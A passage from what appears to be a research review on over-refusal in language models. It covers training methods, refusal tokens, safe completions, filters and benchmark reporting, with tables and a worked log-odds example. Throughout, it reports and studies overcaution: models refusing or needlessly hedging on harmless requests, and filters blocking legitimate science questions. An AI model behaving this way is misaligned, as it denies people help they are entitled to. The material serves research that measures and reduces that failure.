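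With the matched data, the Llama 3 model trained on example answers still refused more often than it originally did on all five harmless test sets, although Xue and colleagues write that this data brought refusals below their original level. The matched data also made the model somewhat less safe than the general data did. The share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model did not refuse rose from 1 to 8 percent with example answers, and from 8 to 25 percent with reinforcement learning. These percentages are approximate because the researchers counted refusals by keyword.

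### A few examples with broad effects

Other experiments reduce over-refusal with a small set of prompts and find improvements on prompts from elsewhere. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, introduced a method called ACTOR, which works on a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, then retrained a single layer of the model towards these targets:

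harmless request: a − αp

harmful request: a + αp

Here a is the model's current activity, p is the part of a that lies along the refusal direction, and α is a small constant. The correction is therefore larger for requests that activate the refusal direction more strongly.

In one test, the researchers used 25 over-refusal prompts from a single benchmark and measured the results on five benchmarks. SCOPE, PHTest and OKTest are also sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama 2 7B answered.

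| Test set | Before training | After 25 XSTest prompts | After 25 OR-Bench-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 80.0 | 96.0 | 94.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 29.5 | 73.1 | 73.9 |
| SCOPE | 52.6 | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| PHTest | 69.6 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| OKTest | 76.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 |

The choice of benchmark for the 25 prompts made almost no difference. Training on XSTest improved the model's OR-Bench-Hard score by 44 points, nearly as much as training on OR-Bench-Hard itself. In both cases, the model still refused about 99 percent of AdvBench's harmful requests.

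The method makes broad effects likely from the start, so this is weaker evidence for a shared cause than it looks. The method moves all harmless requests along one direction, and if refusals of every subject depend on a shared core of features, pushing on that core should affect them all. Both versions also trained on the same harmful requests and the same ordinary harmless ones, which may have caused much of the improvement. Dabas and colleagues found that ten over-refusal prompts were enough for about the same average improvement, but they don't report a version trained without any, which would show how much the 25 prompts contributed.

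Ordinary training on example answers is a fairer test of how far improvements spread, because it does not single out one direction. The researchers trained models this way on prompts from the other four benchmarks and tested them on OKTest. Llama 2 7B improved from 76 to 91 percent, but Google's Gemma 7B improved only from 74 to 75 percent. Gemma's result is little evidence about whether improvements spread, because it hardly improved on the four training benchmarks either.

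Each of these benchmarks covers more than one subject. But XSTest has no separate type for sexual questions, so breaking down the XSTest-trained model's OR-Bench-Hard results by subject would show whether refusals of sexual requests fell as much as refusals of other requests.

Training on FalseReject also reduced outright refusals of harmless requests on other tests, though by less than on its own test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained some base models on 12,000 general examples and others on the same kind of data plus 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests the models did not refuse outright.

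| Model | Test set | General data only | With FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | FalseReject | 57.4 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | OR-Bench-Hard | 44.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | FalseReject | 65.5 | 99.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | OR-Bench-Hard | 53.3 | 77.5 |

The extra examples removed about 97 percent of Llama's outright refusals on FalseReject's test and 36 percent of those on OR-Bench-Hard. For Qwen, they removed 98 and 52 percent. Both models also became slightly safer on SORRY-Bench. Prompt style probably contributes to the smaller improvement on OR-Bench-Hard, since the same process generated FalseReject's training and test prompts. Untrained topics alone can't explain the difference, because the FalseReject examples cover 44 topics.

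Some of the improvement may be refusals that turned into hedging. FalseReject's example answers distinguish safe and unsafe readings of the request, then help with the safe one and urge caution. The scoring counts a careful partial answer as a success for both harmless and harmful requests, so a model that hedged every reply like this could score 100 percent on both. To find out whether over-caution fell or only shifted from refusing to hedging, researchers would have to rate how much needless hedging the new answers contain.

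### How earlier training affects spillover

In very small models, the order of earlier training can determine whether refusals spread to other tasks. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on two simple tasks. Each input contains four strings of five symbols, each followed by a copy of either its first or its last symbol. The network has to infer which rule applies and follow it for a fifth string.

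One group of networks trained on both tasks equally throughout. The other began with 90 percent copy-last examples and moved gradually to an equal mix. The researchers then trained the networks to output a refusal symbol on one of the tasks. One in ten training examples still came from the other task, with its normal answer.

Networks that had begun with an unequal mix of the two tasks learned to refuse one task and seldom refused the other. Networks that had practised both tasks equally also refused the other task often early in this training, then gradually learned to separate the two. The result was similar regardless of which task the researchers chose for refusal and which had come first.

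The researchers traced the difference to how the networks solved the tasks. They disabled the attention block in the second layer by replacing its output with an average. In the networks trained on an unequal mix, accuracy dropped to 2 percent on copy-first but stayed at 99 percent on copy-last. In the networks trained on an equal mix, it dropped to 52 percent on copy-first and 43 percent on copy-last, so both tasks relied on that block. Before refusal training, the internal activity for the two tasks had a cosine similarity close to 1 in the equal-mix networks and close to 0 in the unequal-mix networks. Refusal training then built on whatever components the network already used for the task.

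Only 22 of the 100 networks trained on an equal mix learned both tasks well enough for the comparison, while all 100 of the others did, so those 22 might have been unusual. But Bruijns and colleagues also varied settings such as network size and learning rate, and found less spillover wherever the tasks used more separate components, including in a few settings where networks had developed separate components despite being trained on an equal mix.

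The two groups of networks had the same design and could perform the same tasks. They differed only in the mix of examples over time, and this difference determined whether refusal of one task affected the other. The design and the tasks therefore did not fix the number of separate tendencies. If large language models behave similarly, over-caution could be close to a single trait in one developer's model and several traits in another's, even if the two models refuse equally often. The shared core of refusal features in Gemma would then partly reflect how Google trained it.

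Copying symbols is very different from answering questions about sex or politics. Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far the effect extends to larger models, which learn many overlapping tasks at once. Their result shows that training can create or prevent spillover, but not how often it does so in commercial chatbots.

### A direct test across domains

None of these experiments trains a model on requests from one domain and then measures its refusals in others. To test this directly, researchers would train one copy of a model to answer harmless requests about sex, a second to answer harmless requests about politics and a third to answer harmless requests about violence, then test each copy on all three domains. They would also train a fourth copy on the same number of everyday requests, such as requests for recipes, because any further training might weaken refusals.

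If the domains shared one threshold, training on any one of them would lower refusals in all three. If each domain had its own threshold, refusals would fall only in the trained domain. If over-caution had both general and specific causes, refusals would fall most in the trained domain and less in the others, much as Kim and Kim found for single words.

Raw refusal rates could make a shared threshold look like separate ones. Suppose a model refuses 31 percent of harmless sexual requests and 7 percent of harmless political ones, and training raises a shared threshold by half a standard deviation. The rates fall to 16 and 2 percent. Sexual refusals drop by 15 points and political ones by only 5, although the threshold moved equally for both. Converting the rates to z-scores before comparing them avoids this mistake. The researchers would also need harmful requests from each domain, to tell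 whether training loosened the threshold or made the model better at recognizing harmless requests.

It would be just as informative to train copies of the same model to refuse more requests in one domain, then run the same tests, to see whether adding refusals affects other domains differently from removing them. Kim and Kim found narrow effects from adding refusals, while ACTOR and FalseReject had broad effects from removing them. Models may learn a new refusal as a reaction to particular words but unlearn refusals more generally, though the spread of refusals to maths problems is a clear exception.

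## Choosing between targeted and global training

A developer whose model refuses too many harmless questions about sexual health could make it less cautious about sex alone or about everything. The developer could also train the model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately. The best choice depends on what causes the refusals and on how far a change in one domain spreads to others.

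### A worked example

Suppose that three terms determine how likely the model is to refuse:

log-odds of refusal = g + s + h

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of refusing and the chance of answering, and the logistic function σ turns them back into a probability. General strictness, g, applies to every request and is 0 in this invented example. The domain term, s, applies only to requests from one domain, so here it is 1.5 for sexual requests and 0 for all others. The model's estimate of how harmful the prompt is, h, equals −2 for harmless prompts and +3 for harmful ones.

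A harmless sexual request has log-odds of refusal of 0 + 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is 0.38, so the model refuses 38 percent of such requests. The table shows the refusal rate for each kind of request before and after four possible changes.

| Change | Harmless sexual | Harmful sexual | Harmless, other domains | Harmful, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 99 | 12 | 95 |
| Lower g by 1.5 | 12 | 95 | 3 | 82 |
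| Remove s | 12 | 95 | 12 | 95 |
| Lower s and g by 0.75 each | 12 | 95 | 6 | 90 |
| Lower h of harmless prompts to −3.5 | 12 | 99 | 3 | 95 |

The first four rows differ only in strictness. If over-caution is a single trait within the model, training can move only g, and fixing the sexual-health refusals means answering 18 percent of harmful requests in other domains instead of 5 percent. If the domains have separate thresholds, the developer can remove s and leave the other domains unchanged. If over-caution has both general and specific causes, the result depends on how much of the change spills into g. When half of it does, the model answers about 10 percent of harmful requests in other domains. When a third does, roughly the share that Kim and Kim found for single words, it answers 8 percent.

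In the last row, needless refusals fall in every domain, but the model refuses as many harmful requests as before. This shows that the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than less likely to refuse in general.

Even a perfectly targeted change can lead the model to answer more harmful requests within the targeted domain. Removing s raises the share of harmful sexual requests that the model answers from 1.1 to 4.7 percent. Some of these could be requests for help pressuring someone into sex. A developer who only wants better answers about sexual health should therefore make the model less cautious about that subject, not about sex in general.

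The 38 percent figure alone doesn't show which change is right. A model with g = 1.5 and no domain term also refuses 38 percent of harmless sexual requests, but it refuses 38 percent of harmless requests in every other domain too. For that model, lowering g by 1.5 would be the right fix, and the model would still refuse 95 percent of harmful requests in every domain.

The cause could also be that the model recognizes harmless sexual prompts poorly. Suppose it has no domain term but scores these prompts as more harmful than other harmless prompts, with h at −0.5 instead of −2. Training that loosens the model by 1.5 on sexual requests would then cut its refusals of harmful ones from 95 to 82 percent. A 95 percent refusal rate on harmful sexual requests before training is a warning sign, because we would expect 99 percent from a strict threshold. Telling those two rates apart takes hundreds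 of harmful prompts.

### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, came close to giving a model an adjustable s for each category. They trained Llama 3 8B to begin every reply with a token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. The model assigns each token a probability, and an operator can set how probable the refusal token must be before the model uses it. The operator can change this threshold without retraining the model. Subtracting 1.5 from the log-odds of a refusal token for sexual requests would have the same effect as removing s.

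One version of the model had separate markers for five kinds of refusal. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1 for two of them, so the model would refuse those requests more readily. They also tried the same threshold on a version with a single refusal marker. The table shows the percentage of requests each version refused.

| Kind of request | Separate markers, default | Separate markers, two thresholds lowered | Single marker, threshold lowered |
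|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person (lowered) | 85.2 | 90.1 | 93.8 |
| No determinable answer (lowered) | 85.6 | 93.6 | 88.5 |
| Incomplete | 88.8 | 90.1 | 95.0 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 85.4 | 89.2 | 94.8 |
| Unsafe | 99.2 | 98.7 | 100 |
| Harmless but similar to the others | 11.6 | 11.9 | 22.8 |

Refusals of harmless requests hardly changed with separate markers, but rose from a default of 13.3 percent to 22.8 percent with a single marker. The separation was imperfect, since refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities rose by 4 points although their threshold stayed the same.

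These five categories are reasons for refusing, and all unsafe requests share one marker whatever their subject. The experiment therefore shows that separate control is possible, but not that it would work for sex and politics. Overlapping categories could also be a problem. When Jain and colleagues blocked one marker at a time, the model still refused many requests in that marker's category under a different marker. Someone who asks for stock tips, for instance, wants both an opinion and current information that the model lacks. Similarly, a model with a relaxed threshold for sexual content could still refuse a question about abortion pills because it is medical.

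The markers can also be wrong. The single-marker model refused in 46 of 323 replies after producing the marker for an answer. The training data must also include harmless requests that resemble the refused ones. When the researchers trained a model on 2,000 refusals of questions about dates and recent events, without such examples, its refusals of ordinary trivia questions rose from almost none to about 15 percent. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dates prevented the rise.

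Methods that edit the model itself may be less selective. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes edits meant to make models refuse one category of request, such as crime or sexual content. Their effects carried over to other categories, most strongly in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Safe completions

OpenAI changed what its training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide whether to comply or refuse. With safe completions, a model learns to give as much help as the safety rules allow, and each reply earns

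reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for the exact current and wiring needed to set off fireworks from a distance. A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and general advice about certified firing systems 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general advice. For a harmless question about chlamydia tests, a full answer scores 1 on both and easily beats a refusal.

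The method depends on accurate safety scores. If the grader mistakenly gives the full chlamydia answer 0.5 for safety, a vague reply that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets a higher reward. Training would then teach the model to hedge needlessly where it used to refuse.

To isolate the effect of safe completions, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear. Among safe replies, it scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale when requests were malicious, but only slightly higher when they were harmless. Human reviewers compared the two versions on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion version's replies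 safe, compared with 87 percent of the other version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30 percent.

In the controlled comparison, safety also fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal acts, though the researchers think these extra failures were mostly less severe. The small gain on harmless requests matters more to the developer in the worked example than the large gain on malicious ones. The prompts included erotic content, but the researchers don't report how often either version refused harmless sexual questions.

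*DUAL-Bench* (2025), an outside test, found that safe completions were still rare in models that take both images and text. The GPT-5 family had the highest rate, averaging only 7.9 percent. Newer models may do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also makes fewer needless refusals, a combination that a looser refusal threshold alone would not produce.

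Training on FalseReject also aims to improve discernment, and it worked most clearly on models trained to reason before answering. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that a Llama 3 8B model trained only on general reasoning examples responded safely to 33 percent of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests. Adding 1,300 FalseReject examples raised this to 98 percent, while outright refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 2 percent to none. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same. Here too, the improvement may have come with more hedging.

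### Written policies

A developer can also write different rules for different domains. OpenAI's safe-completion training sorts safety-related prompts into categories, such as erotic content or privacy, each with a written policy that defines an unsafe reply. For illicit behaviour, the company replaced a rule against giving advice or instructions with one against making a harmful act materially easier. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still refuse if the user says they intend to cause harm. OpenAI published no separate test of this rule change, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new rule rather than the new reward.

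The opposite approach is to write one general principle. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) had a language model choose which of two replies was better for humanity, then used these choices to train an assistant with 175 billion parameters. Human raters found it almost as helpful and harmless as an assistant trained on principles about particular harms. The general principle also discouraged several faults that it didn't mention, such as stated desires for power, though slightly less well than principles written for those faults. Kundu and colleagues concluded that detailed principles still give finer control.

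*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out a drawback of a principle as brief as "good for humanity". A model will interpret the phrase using its training data, which may represent some perspectives better than others, and the developer may not discover the resulting bias before release. If many of the texts treat sex as shameful, for example, the model could apply the principle too cautiously to sexual health. A policy that explicitly permits factual answers about contraception and infections makes this error less likely.

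### Filters and system prompts

Filters can be even more targeted than policies because they leave the model unchanged. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos has fewer filters in some areas. When a filter on Fable catches a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

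An average over all sessions is a poor measure of what happens in the affected subjects. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Such filters mostly hinder researchers in those fields, and most other users rarely encounter them.

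A filter can make a global reduction in strictness safer, although it can't fix over-refusal by itself because it can only add refusals. In the worked example, lowering g by 1.5 leaves the model refusing 82 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones outside the sexual domain. Suppose a filter for those domains blocks three quarters of the harmful requests that the model would answer, and 2 percent of the harmless ones. The combined system then refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones, compared with 95 and 12 percent originally. This works only if the filter is good at catching the harmful requests that the model misses.

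System prompts can make a similar adjustment across many subjects at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of the model with and without the system prompt used on the company's website, with the production filters off in both cases. The prompt raised the share of harmless replies to harmful requests from 94.67 to 99.53 percent, and the share of harmless requests needlessly refused from 0 to 0.34 percent. This is a very good trade-off if the harmless test requests resemble what people ask, but the refusal rate of zero without the prompt suggests they were too easy to reveal much over-caution.

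### Arguments for global training

Developers can't anticipate every subject users will ask about, so training on a fixed list will miss some. In *PsychoSafe* (Hugging Face *Daily Papers*), researchers used 8,019 examples from five areas of psychological risk to train a model to give refusals that support people in crisis. The model learned to refuse and refer people to help almost perfectly in those areas, but the skill carried over poorly to other requests.

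Wide coverage is clearly an advantage when training improves discernment. But it can be dangerous when training lowers strictness, because the model also becomes more lenient in high-risk domains that nobody thought to test.

Global training also needs less data. Dabas and colleagues needed only 25 over-refusal prompts, whereas targeted training requires separate examples for each domain. But a global change can affect every domain, so the developer still has to test them all.

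A single threshold would also prevent inconsistent treatment of questions that belong to two domains. In the worked example, the model refuses a harmless question 38 percent of the time if it treats the question as sexual, but only 12 percent if it treats it as medical. Questions about contraception are both, so a small change in wording could decide whether the user gets an answer. But a model can be consistent without being equally strict about everything, just as a doctor can apply the same principles throughout and still be more careful with opioids than with eye drops. When a question belongs to two domains, a developer could write a policy on which rule applies.

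### Arguments for targeted training

The best argument for targeted training is that the same mistake does more harm in some domains than in others. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sensitive requests outside the sexual domain are harmful. Lowering g by 1.5 prevents about 890 needless refusals and makes the model answer about 13 more harmful requests, a ratio of roughly 66 to 1. Most people would probably accept that ratio for requests to write insults but not for requests about biological weapons, so no single value of g suits both.

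Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of over-refusal research, *Say No Too Often*, that safety boundaries also differ between fields such as healthcare, finance and law. They add that general methods are hard to adapt to a field without its own benchmark. Global training might reduce the average number of refusals but still leave a hospital's chatbot too cautious to use.

Developers' tests show that problems often arise in particular domains. Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but also worse responses than before in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt largely fixed these responses. Making the models stricter overall could have made them over-cautious on other subjects.

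Training that targets one domain still involves a trade-off within it. Anthropic reports that in coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. Spillover into other domains can also weaken the case for targeting, but adding harmful requests from those domains to the training data, with refusals as the correct replies, might keep g steady while s falls. Discernment training can also be targeted, for example by pairing harmless sexual-health questions with harmful ones on the same subject. This is the most promising place to start because it doesn't have to make the model less safe.

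### What developers should report

To show whether a change worked, developers should publish refusal rates by domain for matched harmful and harmless prompts, before and after training. For example, a harmless question about when a chlamydia test becomes reliable could be paired with a request for help faking a negative result. Developers should include domains they didn't train on, because spillover would appear there.

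The *RefusalBench* benchmark by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) is a useful example from biology. It is unrelated to Muhamed and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Weidener and colleagues' version has 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in each set are identical except for the target, which is first an ordinary human protein, then one from a dangerous pathogen, and then a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Another 15 prompts are requests for help with clearly harmful goals.

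Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused every clearly harmful prompt, but also about 95 percent of the research tasks. xAI's Grok 4.20 also refused every clearly harmful prompt, yet ranked only seventh of 19 models by overall refusals. It was the best at refusing the riskiest research tasks while answering the ordinary ones. Refusing the riskiest tasks isn't always right, because they still have legitimate uses, so the separate set of clearly harmful prompts is an important check.

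Weidener and colleagues summarise each model with Youden's J, the refusal rate for the riskiest tasks minus the rate for ordinary ones. A developer should publish both rates as well as J, because J can rise when only the threshold has moved. In the worked example, removing s raises J for harmful and harmless sexual requests from 0.61 to 0.83, although the model is no better at telling them apart.

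An overall over-refusal rate can hide a serious problem in one policy area. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 16 areas but published only the overall rates. If the areas had equal numbers of prompts, the 0.34 percent rate on its website could come entirely from one area where the model refused more than 5 percent of harmless requests.

The developer also needs enough prompts in each domain to detect a change. With one set of 100 harmful prompts before training and a different set of 100 after, a fall in refusals from 95 to 90 percent is only about 1.3 standard errors. An 80 percent chance of detecting that fall requires roughly 430 prompts in each test, though fewer may be enough if both tests use the same prompts.

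Developers should report model refusals, filter blocks, and hedging separately. They should also report how often the model gives harmful help, because with safe completions a reply can be safe without being a refusal. Measuring harmful help requires more than one judge. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but only weakly about harmful compliance (0.356). They disagreed most about replies that combined warnings with partial or indirect help, which are common in models trained to avoid outright refusals.
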